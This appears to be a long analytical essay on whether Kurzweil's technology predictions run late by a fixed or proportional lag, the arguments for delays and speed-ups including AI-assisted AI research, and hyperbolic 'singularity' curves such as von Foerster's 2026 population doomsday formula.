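The Hubble telescope shows the danger of fitting a more complicated curve. According to a recollection in NASA Watch's *Two Ways of Looking at Webb Space Telescope Delays*, somebody in Berkeley's astronomy department made a similar plot shortly before Hubble's launch. A straight line through the points gave a launch much later than the advertised date. A quadratic curve through the same points never reached a launch, but Hubble was launched in 1990.

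Engineers had known designs to finish for both telescopes, so the delays were likely to stop at some point, but no one has yet designed the merger Kurzweil predicts.

### Ten years late, or half as fast?

After volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, readers discussed online whether his mistakes followed a pattern. Some had suggested that his predictions for 2009 described 2019 fairly well. One reader gave a probability of about 15% that Kurzweil is basically right but ten years early, about 25% that he is basically right but expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, and 60% to something else.

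If Kurzweil's predictions are consistently ten years early, those for 2009 should come true in 2019 and those for 2019 in 2029. If progress since 1999 has run at half the speed he expected, the 2009 predictions should still come true in 2019, but the 2019 predictions should take until 2039.

Another way to compare them is to ask which year of Kurzweil's schedule the world has reached.

| Calendar year | If he is ten years early | If progress runs at half his speed |
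|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2009 | 2009 |
| 2026 | 2016 | mid-2012 |
| 2029 | 2019 | 2014 |
| 2039 | 2029 | 2019 |
| 2055 | 2045 | 2027 |
| 2091 | 2081 | 2045 |

At the end of 2026, the two lag assumptions place the present only about three and a half years apart on Kurzweil's timeline, at roughly 2012 and 2016. His 1999 book has no chapter on either year to compare with the present, so the first good opportunity to tell which assumption fits better is in 2029.

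The obvious test is to have people grade the same 105 statements again by the same rules. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed volunteers to judge only whether a statement was accurate, not whether it was bold or trivial, and to be strict about exact dates. For example, a prediction of a great pandemic "in 2018" would have been wrong, but "around 2018" would have been right or nearly right. New graders would need to be equally strict about 2029, because otherwise a better score might only reflect more lenient grading.

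The score should rise from its 24% in 2019 under any of the rules, because most of the statements describe things that stay true once they become true. A higher score in 2029 would therefore not be enough to confirm the ten-year rule, and the size of the rise would matter. If Kurzweil is ten years early, most of the list should be true in 2029. If progress runs at half his speed, the world in 2029 will be only halfway from his 2009 to his 2019, and most of the list won't be true until 2039. Under the square rule, most of it wouldn't be true until 2059.

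Two of the predictions for 2019 suggest that no single rule for the lag will fit them all. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, objected to one of them because people could have only very limited exchanges with an on-screen character, such as choosing one of five replies in a video game. By 2025 AI could pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation, so that objection stopped applying sooner than either clock predicts. The same post lists Kurzweil's prediction of a life expectancy above 100, when the American figure was 78.9. At the long-run American gain of about 0.2 years per year, the remaining 21 years would take more than a century, far longer than even the square rule allows.

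The comparison's starting point is also uncertain. Letters from Prometheus reports that many of the 2009 predictions still false in 2012 had come true by 2020, but not whether most had. When a reader in the 2020 discussion asked whether anyone had established that most had, the reply was a link to a thread on another forum. The ten well-known predictions whose lags appear earlier give the starting point some support. The five with a ten-year horizon have a median lag of nine years. One of these five hasn't come true yet, but its date won't change the median as long as its lag is the longest. But the individual lags run from zero to at least 17 years.

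Another objection to excusing late predictions by a lag concerns timing. A commenter on *Kurzweil's predictions*, the discussion of an earlier grading exercise, argued that if everyone expects something to happen eventually, "good timing is the only impressive part" of predicting it ten years ahead. A lag chosen after the misses can make almost any forecaster look right, so it should be credited only if it yields a new prediction, as the ten-year rule does for 2029.

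### Why the record cannot choose a rule

To tell a constant lag from a proportional one, you need known lags at two different horizons. Kurzweil's record has several at about ten years and hardly any at twenty. Of the four twenty-year predictions among the ten, only the one about neural networks has come true, and it was on time. The other three are at least seven years late, so their eventual lag could be ten years, twenty years or more. If all three are still unfulfilled in 2030, a ten-year lag will be wrong for all of them, but half speed, where predictions take twice as long as forecast, could not be ruled out until 2039.

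Nor do the two rules exclude each other. A forecaster can be wrong about both the starting level and the speed, in which case

lag = c + (k − 1) × h.

A ten-year prediction would also come true ten years late if progress took one and a half times as long as predicted, plus a fixed delay of five years. Counting from 1999, this puts the 2019 predictions in 2034 and the singularity in 2073. Other mixtures of fixed delay and slower progress can give any date between 2055 and 2091.

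The result also depends on the base year. With k = 2, the singularity arrives in 2091 counting from 1999, in 2085 counting from 2005, and in 2066 counting from 2024, when Kurzweil repeated his 2045 prediction. A later base year is right only if he had reassessed the state of technology and corrected his starting point. In 2005 he was still using the curve from his 2001 essay, and in 2024 he kept 2045 although the hardware was behind, so the earlier base years seem fairer.

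Very short horizons make the proportional rule useless. Kurzweil's chart put insect-level computing in 2001, two years after 1999. In 2024, 25 years after 1999, Piekniewski was still waiting for a machine with an insect's abilities, so k is at least 12.5. Applying that k to 2045 gives 2574 at the earliest. That date isn't credible, but it comes from the same evidence as 2068, which looks reasonable.

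Even when a milestone has arrived, its date can be uncertain by decades. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet could count as fulfilling that forecast in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Kurzweil's predictions have the same problem with words like "common" and "routinely", so their lag depends on how judges interpret those words.

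Technology forecasts may not usually run late, so a general correction for optimism may not improve them. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, as the proportional and growing rules would predict, but forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Errors can therefore grow with the horizon without forecasts becoming more optimistic on average. Open Philanthropy includes this study among those whose limitations make it hard to learn much from them, so it doesn't prove that forecasters are unbiased. It does mean that any correction to Kurzweil's date for lateness has to be based on his own record,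 not on a rule about forecasters in general.

A single lag may not fit predictions of such different kinds, which is a more basic problem. By Kurzweil's own tally for 2009, as IEEE Spectrum reported it, some predictions were on time and two were about ten years off, though he had made them all equally far ahead. One reader in the 2020 discussion expected no consistent fixed or proportional delay, just a mix of right, premature and wrong predictions.

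Another reader looked for patterns in the volunteers' grades with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in the data. The largest component explained only 14% of the variation, and the next three explained 11%, 9% and 8%, so no single factor dominated. This doesn't support the idea that all the predictions run late in the same way, but it is weak evidence about timing because the volunteers graded how true each statement was in 2019, not when it would come true.

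Human-level AI is a stronger counterexample. Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, 30 years ahead, which is a longer horizon than any prediction tested so far. A constant lag of ten years would put it in 2039, half speed in 2059 and the square rule in 2119. At the end of 2026 it looks roughly on time. If it arrives by 2029, all three rules will have failed for AI at the horizon where they differ most, even if they work for other things.

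The merger depends on medicine and materials, where the ten predictions still offer no completed lag to put into any of the formulas.

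## Why might the lag widen, and why might it shrink?

Since Kurzweil gave the singularity a date, critics have argued that it would come late or never. Nearly all of them assumed that people would keep doing the research. As of the end of 2026, AI does a growing share of it, which badly weakens some of their arguments but barely affects others. The effect depends largely on whether a milestone needs better software, better hardware or changes to the human body.

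### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the more deeply researchers study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to understand it. They called this the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that the closer neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find.

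AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Allen saw only three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain in enough detail to run it, or create something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, a copied brain would not run unless researchers knew how its parts behave, and the same difficulties slowed AI research.

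Kurzweil replied to Allen within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He argued that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, because its design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", which means seeing only the next difficulty. He recalled that researchers had collected only 1% of the genome halfway through the Human Genome Project, but the amount was doubling every year, so they finished after seven more doublings.

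The genome example is weaker than it looks because sequencing means reading letters, which machines can speed up, whereas Allen was writing about understanding. Two decades after finishing the sequence, researchers still do not know what much of it does.

Other replies denied that progress depended on understanding the brain. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning would let people simulate a brain without understanding it. A commenter on the forum post *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* thought Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence. The commenter was right, since developers built today's AI from scratch with little knowledge of the brain. Allen had dismissed that route, and Kurzweil had not relied on it.

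The complexity brake did not stop AI, but it still applies to the merger, because an interface that writes to millions of places in the brain requires the understanding that Allen said would come slowly.

### Ideas that cost more to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured a similar effect across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity halved every 13 years in the economy as a whole, and it also fell for crop yields and medicine.

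Moore's law therefore held only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Their number rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. Price-performance needs another 39 or 40 doublings to go from its 2023 level to the 10²⁶ calculations per second in Kurzweil's 2045 calculation. If it behaves like chip density, the last doubling will take over 200 times as much research effort as the first. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take roughly 15% longer than the one before, and the lag would widen with every milestone.

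Kurzweil's equations leave this out. In his model, knowledge grows in proportion to spending and computing power, however much people have already discovered.

His best answer today is that AI can supply the extra researchers. The economics blog Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. It reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas in that field are probably getting harder to find too. But it also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Fifty times the labour would be enough for about 28 more doublings of the kind Bloom's team measured, if labour were the only constraint.

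### Has change already peaked?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, thinks the pace of change is at its maximum and will soon decline. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) returns to 28 turning points he had compiled from thirteen sources two decades earlier. They run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil used the same data in 2005 to illustrate acceleration.

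Modis assumes that all 28 are equally important. He also assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds, multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The complexity added by milestone *i* is then

ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ,

where I is the importance and ΔTᵢ is the number of years until the next one. The closer together the milestones come, the faster complexity is rising. He fits two curves to these values, with the milestone's number in place of the calendar year. One is an exponential. The other is the bell-shaped curve that gives the slope of an S-curve, also called a logistic.

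| Milestone | Date on the S-curve | Date on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. Modis saw none of the first five and concluded that the S-curve is right.

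He has good grounds for rejecting that exponential, but Kurzweil did not use it to calculate 2045. The case for a peak is much weaker, because it depends on a single gap between two loosely dated clusters. The two curves fit the history about equally well except at the most recent point, the 45 years between the cluster around 1950 (the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA) and the one around 1995.

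What counts as a milestone is also a matter of judgement. Modis suggests that achievements in AI, robotics and bioengineering could together make up the milestone due in 2033. If historians date that cluster to 2026 instead, it will have come 31 years after the last milestone, the shortest gap on the list. The next gap would be a better test. Modis's S-curve puts it at 45 years. A singularity in 2045 would surely count as a milestone of this size, and it would arrive 33 years earlier than his curve predicts.

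### Improvement that runs out

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepts superhuman AI but not a runaway process. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he put superhuman AI 30 or 40 years away, between 2046 and 2056, and gave several reasons why its intelligence might then level off.

One is arithmetic. Suppose that an AI improves itself by half, and that each later generation adds only half as much as the one before. Its intelligence, starting from 1, is then

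1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

If each improvement is smaller than the last, a system can keep improving forever without exceeding twice its starting level. Chalmers's four-year route to infinite speed uses the same kind of series, but the time each improvement takes shrinks instead of its size. Logic alone can't determine whether the time or the size shrinks faster in practice.

The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 ÷ 2). But by the same rule, a team with intelligence 1 could design only a mind of intelligence 1, and Naam assumes it built one of intelligence 2. Adjusting the formula to fit that assumption gives the AI's successor an intelligence of 2.8 and the next one 3.4, with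 later generations approaching 4. Progress still levels off, but each generation is more intelligent than the last.

One of the strongest arguments, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. He also pointed out that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, and that exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows even faster.

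Ten years later, his speech-recognition example is no longer decisive, because AI developers use AI to improve AI. His other points don't show where the ceiling is. AI has already solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians couldn't, so it must be above human level in that field.

### Where is the economic boom?

If technology as a whole were accelerating, workers' output per hour should be growing at a rising rate. Letters from Prometheus gives the American figures.

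| Period | Total productivity growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1984 | 112% | 2.2% |
| 1985–2019 | 73% | 1.6% |
| 1990–2004 | 36% | 2.1% |
| 2005–2019 | 18% | 1.1% |

Drawing on Kurzweil's book, a TCS Daily columnist reasoned in 2005 that if innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too, from 3.5% a year to 7% in the following decade. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, American economic growth stayed on its old trend from 2002 to 2024, exceeding 3.5% only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that there was a "productivity puzzle".

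Part of the answer may be that productivity statistics miss free services. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* gives the example of free calls on WhatsApp and Messenger, which a couple of hundred engineers provided to about four billion people. The statistics count the engineers' hours but not the calls, so productivity appears to fall. That could hide a lot of progress in software. The explanation is less convincing for transport, housing or medicine, where people pay for most of what they get.

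In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always 20 years away. His October post reprints his review of Kurzweil's book, first published as *Singularity draft review* (2005). He wrote then that computing was advancing rapidly while progress in most other things had become very slow. For example, the average American was spending more time in the car to shop and get to work than a generation earlier.

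Quiggin attributes the contrast to the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more of it people buy when the price falls. If the price halves every two years and the elasticity is 1.2, spending on computation rises by about 7% a year, and computing gradually comes to dominate the economy. If the elasticity is 0.8, spending falls by about 7% a year, and computing eventually becomes nearly free and stops contributing to growth. Only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the steady growth of recent decades.

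The elasticity for AI chips looks well above 1 so far, since buyers are spending over 50% more on them each year even as the price per operation falls. But some of that spending is a bet on future demand. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) wrote in late November that AI may transform coding and mathematics while leaving other fields largely unaffected. He found this "a bit more plausible" than AI taking over the economy, and thought it would halt the data-centre boom.

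### Power, parts and promises

Data centre growth also faced limits in 2026. In its November outlook, which Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are slowing that growth. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support.

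The computing power of new AI chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, a pace that would multiply it nearly a hundredfold in five years. If the electricity supply only doubled in that time, chips would have to do far more work per unit of electricity. Still, utilities can build power lines and manufacturers can build factories, so shortages like these should cause a constant lag rather than a growing one.

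A deliberate slowdown could last longer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies on 12 September to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

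On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. If laboratories adopted this rule, no growth curve could predict the date of superintelligence, because the wait at each limit would depend on how long the safeguards took. So far it is only a proposal, and the laboratories would first have to agree on how to measure ability.

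Noahpinion doubts that merely slowing AI would achieve much. Halving the pace of AI would move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to about 2037. These delays are short because the dates are close, and the same policy would push a 2045 date back by 19 years.

### Milestones that came early

Expert panels have predicted several AI milestones too late, whereas Kurzweil's mistake was to predict too early. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach various abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

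| Milestone | Panel | Median forecast | Realised | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A school history essay that earns a high grade | AI researchers, 2016 | 2026 | about 2023 | about −3 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | AI researchers, 2016 | about 2050 | 2025 | about −25 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | −5 |
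| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | −10 |

Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by the end of that year, and the experts 8.6%. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90.

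A list like this exaggerates how early AI milestones arrive because it leaves out predicted milestones that are overdue and still haven't happened. Kurzweil's average leaves them out too. The 2016 panel also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and none did.

Even so, forecasting 34 years for something that took nine is a huge error. Patel's explanation is that developers can automatically check answers in mathematics and programming, so they can give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Folding a shirt is much harder to practise on that scale.

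### AI that speeds up AI research

For years the evidence that AI made its own developers faster was poor. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them 20% of their time. In a February 2026 update on a later trial, METR (2026) said its estimate of the speedup from AI was probably too low, because the study was missing the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most.

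By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's warning that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output.

Research may speed up less than coding does, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that the other half, such as deciding what to try and interpreting results, can't go any faster. Even instant coding would then only double the output. METR's Thomas Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate the effect on all of a researcher's work in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. He concluded that total output had plausibly more than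 doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best evidence so far, because Anthropic gave METR's researchers eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

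The result also surprised forecasters. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff reported being 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the advances behind its Mythos model came without significant help from AI.

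At roughly twice the expected speed, the 16 years Kurzweil puts between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity would shrink to about eight, ending around 2037. A slowdown that halved Anthropic's current pace would only return it to its pace in 2024 and 2025.

METR saw no clear sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this. A doubling over one year also does not prove that the next doubling will come faster. For that to happen, AI would have to get better at choosing research directions, which it still does badly.

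### One late link

A delay can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where it falls. If one milestone has to wait for another, the earlier delay carries over and any new delay is added to it. A milestone that needs several things at once arrives with the slowest of them. If a merger needed four independent advances, each with an even chance of being on time, the chance of all four being on time would be one in sixteen.

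Kurzweil's merger comes after human-level AI, so a delay in AI would delay the merger too. But early AI would bring the merger forward only if it also sped up work on the interface.

For software, the reasons for the lag to shrink now look stronger than the reasons for it to widen. Developers can copy a program instantly and test it in minutes, and the program can help write its successor. The factors most likely to slow progress are the supply of chips and electricity, and a decision by governments or companies to go slower.

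Hardware is in between. AI can help design chips, but Bloom's figures come from this industry, and no program can shorten the construction of a factory or a power line by much. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer sums up this barrier as "bits are easy, atoms are hard". Price-performance is therefore unlikely to return to Kurzweil's curve, even if AI arrives on time without it.

The strongest causes of delay are biological, because researchers must understand the brain and wait to see what an implant does to it. If each generation of implants took four years to design and six to test in people, AI that made design ten times faster would shorten the total only from ten years to 6.4. At that pace, four generations starting in 2029, each with ten times as many channels as the last, would put ten million channels into people in about 2055.

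## Do long-run growth curves point to the same date?

Several researchers have predicted the date of a singularity by fitting curves to world population, economic output or lists of historical turning points, rather than to computing trends. Each curve becomes infinite in a particular year. These years run from 2026 to 2079, a range that includes 2045. The most famous prediction was Friday 13 November 2026, which passed without a singularity.

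### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same. It grows hyperbolically when the growth rate itself rises in step with some power of the quantity. Let x be the quantity, and let a and e be positive constants. Then

dx/dt = a x^(1+e).

Starting from x₀ in year t₀, x becomes infinite in the year

t₀ + 1/(a e x₀^e).

If x₀ = 1, a = 0.01 and e = 1, the quantity starts growing at 1% a year and, by the formula, becomes infinite after 1/0.01 = 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12½.

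| Years from the start | Hyperbolic growth, starting at 1% a year | Exponential growth at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 100 | infinite | 2.7 |

Unlike Kurzweil's double exponential, which gives a date only once he has chosen a threshold, a hyperbola supplies its own.

Since the growth rate at any moment is g = a x^e, the formula for the time left simplifies to 1/(e × g). With growth of 2% a year, the curve reaches infinity in 50 years if e is 1 and in 100 years if e is ½. The date therefore depends on the latest growth rate and on e, which researchers can estimate only from how growth rates changed in the past.

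### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known calculation of this kind in *Science* in November 1960, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They proposed that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population can control its environment better and grow faster. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, multiply until they are competing for food and space, and then their numbers level off.

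They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit for the number of people N in year t was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is very close to 1, so the growth rate is almost proportional to the population. The typical error was 7%, which is small for a formula covering two thousand years.

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the fit had a margin of 5½ years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper called the date "doomsday" and said that people by then would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

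The formula did well for three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The table compares the formula with the years in which the population reached each billion, taken from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The last row uses the United Nations estimate in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

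The final column is a new calculation. If e is exactly 1, the population multiplied by the number of years left until the date is constant, so any two points determine the date. For example, two billion people in 1927 and three billion in 1960 give a date of 2026, because 2 × 99 and 3 × 66 are both 198.

| Year | Actual population, billions | Von Foerster's formula, billions | Date from this point and the one before |
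|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2039 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 2059 |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 76 | 2092 |

The population growth rate peaked around the time the paper came out. IBTimes UK gives the peak as about 2.3% a year in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette put it at 2.1% in 1970. Between 1974 and 1987, growth averaged 1.7% a year, but the formula required about 2.1%. The total still looked right because the population had risen above the curve in the 1960s and fell below it only around 1993. Anyone checking the growth rate instead of the total could have seen the failure well before then.

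After 1974, the date implied by the growth curve moved later by more than a year each year, and at that rate it would never arrive. The November 2026 date was obsolete decades before that month came.

### What people made of the day

Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, citing Popular Science, also reports his view that the picture was right at the moment it stopped being right.

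The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the paper in *Science* shortly before the day. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that he found the hyperbola had consistently been more accurate than demographers' projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks the mistake was to treat one period's conditions as permanent. For example, somebody in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

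Sources disagree on whether von Foerster believed in the date. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to encourage people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. But SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that he and his co-authors vigorously defended the mathematics and the conclusions when mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous".

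The paper supports Rocha to some extent, since its warning ends with a remedy that would make the prediction false. It proposes that society cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Something very like this has happened, as the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

### A second date, about 2052

Johansen and Sornette, two physicists then at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the exercise with more kinds of data. They used world population and economic output from the year 0 to the late 1990s, and share indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that goes back to 1790. Their main estimate of the date is 2052, plus or minus ten years.

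Simpler curves gave later dates. The equation

p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^z,

where t_c is the critical date and z is negative, puts the population singularity in 2078. The same equation gives 2067 for one American share index and 2068 for the Dow. To explain the ups and downs around the curve, Johansen and Sornette added a wave that oscillates faster and faster as the date approaches. The best fit for population then moved to 2056, and a second solution gave 2079.

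The range of ten years either way shows how far the estimated date moved when Johansen and Sornette refitted the population curve after leaving out a few of the earliest or latest points, or adding one for 1999. It is not a probability. Leaving out everything after 1970 gave a markedly different result. The equation with the wave also has seven adjustable numbers, which is a lot for a short list of population estimates. Economic output doesn't supply a separate estimate of the date, because Johansen and Sornette set t_c by hand at 2040, 2050 and 2060 for that series and found that all three fitted satisfactorily.

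Their fit to the Dow made nearer-term predictions, putting the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, a few years late, and it is still far below 100,000.

Johansen and Sornette read the date as the centre of an abrupt change to a different regime, not as the moment when the population becomes infinite, just as a smooth mathematical curve can signal when a material will break. Friction and the finite size of the Earth would round off the peak, so the slowdown in population growth since 1970 would be a sign that the change has begun. They add that 1970 was only about 80 years before the date, or 4% of the period they studied.

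That 4% understates the error, because most of a hyperbola's growth comes in its last few decades. World population doubled fewer than four times as it grew from about 300 million two thousand years ago to four billion in 1974, but the curve required infinitely many more doublings in the remaining 80 years. Reading the slowdown as part of the transition also makes the theory hard to test, since continued acceleration would have supported it too.

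### Turning points and world output

In 2018 the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the list of 28 turning points that Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had used. Like Modis, Korotayev judged the rate of change by the gaps between milestones, and found that it followed roughly

2 / (2029 − t) milestones per year.

On this curve, the gap between milestones is about half the time left until 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Korotayev thought these years were more likely to mark a turning point, after which change would slow down, than an explosion in technology.

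The fit is very close, but the data are the weakest in this group. Historians choose milestones after the fact, and they can list many more recent events than ancient ones. Johansen and Sornette describe a related finding by Sergei Kapitza, that the lengths of historical epochs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. On any such list, the gaps shrink towards the date it was compiled, so a historian who made one in 1900 would have found a singularity early in the twentieth century.

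The recent end of the list matters much more than its mix of cosmic and human events. Modis reports that his curves barely change if he drops the first two milestones and starts with the formation of the solar system. But Korotayev's equation implies new milestones around 2010 and 2020, each as important as nuclear energy or the internet, and Modis saw none.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, took a more careful approach to world output in 2020. His series went back about twelve thousand years. He used a hyperbolic growth equation with a random term added, so that good and bad luck can speed or slow everything that follows. In outline,

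change in output = a x^(1+e) + ordinary growth or decay + a random shock.

Such a model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one, and Roodman's median was about 2047. Like Johansen and Sornette, he did not take infinity literally. He saw the infinite result as evidence that the economy may be much less stable over the long run than the steady growth of recent decades suggests.

Allowing for chance is an improvement, but it doesn't make the ancient figures more reliable. Nobody kept national accounts in antiquity, so economists estimate ancient output largely from population. Johansen and Sornette note that population figures for past centuries themselves come from some kind of statistical model. A smooth curve through such figures partly reflects the assumptions used to produce them.

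Different hyperbolas can also fit the same figures. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* notes that von Foerster's formula also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100. That is more than 70 years after the original date, far outside its margin of 5½ years.

### Could AI restore the feedback?

The best defence of these curves is that they describe most of recorded history better than exponentials do. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the world's population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million and 47 years to double from two billion.

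The growth also has a plausible mechanism. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and wealth, and for most of history more food and wealth allowed more children to survive. That last step stopped holding in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children, so more wealth no longer led to a proportionally larger number of thinkers.

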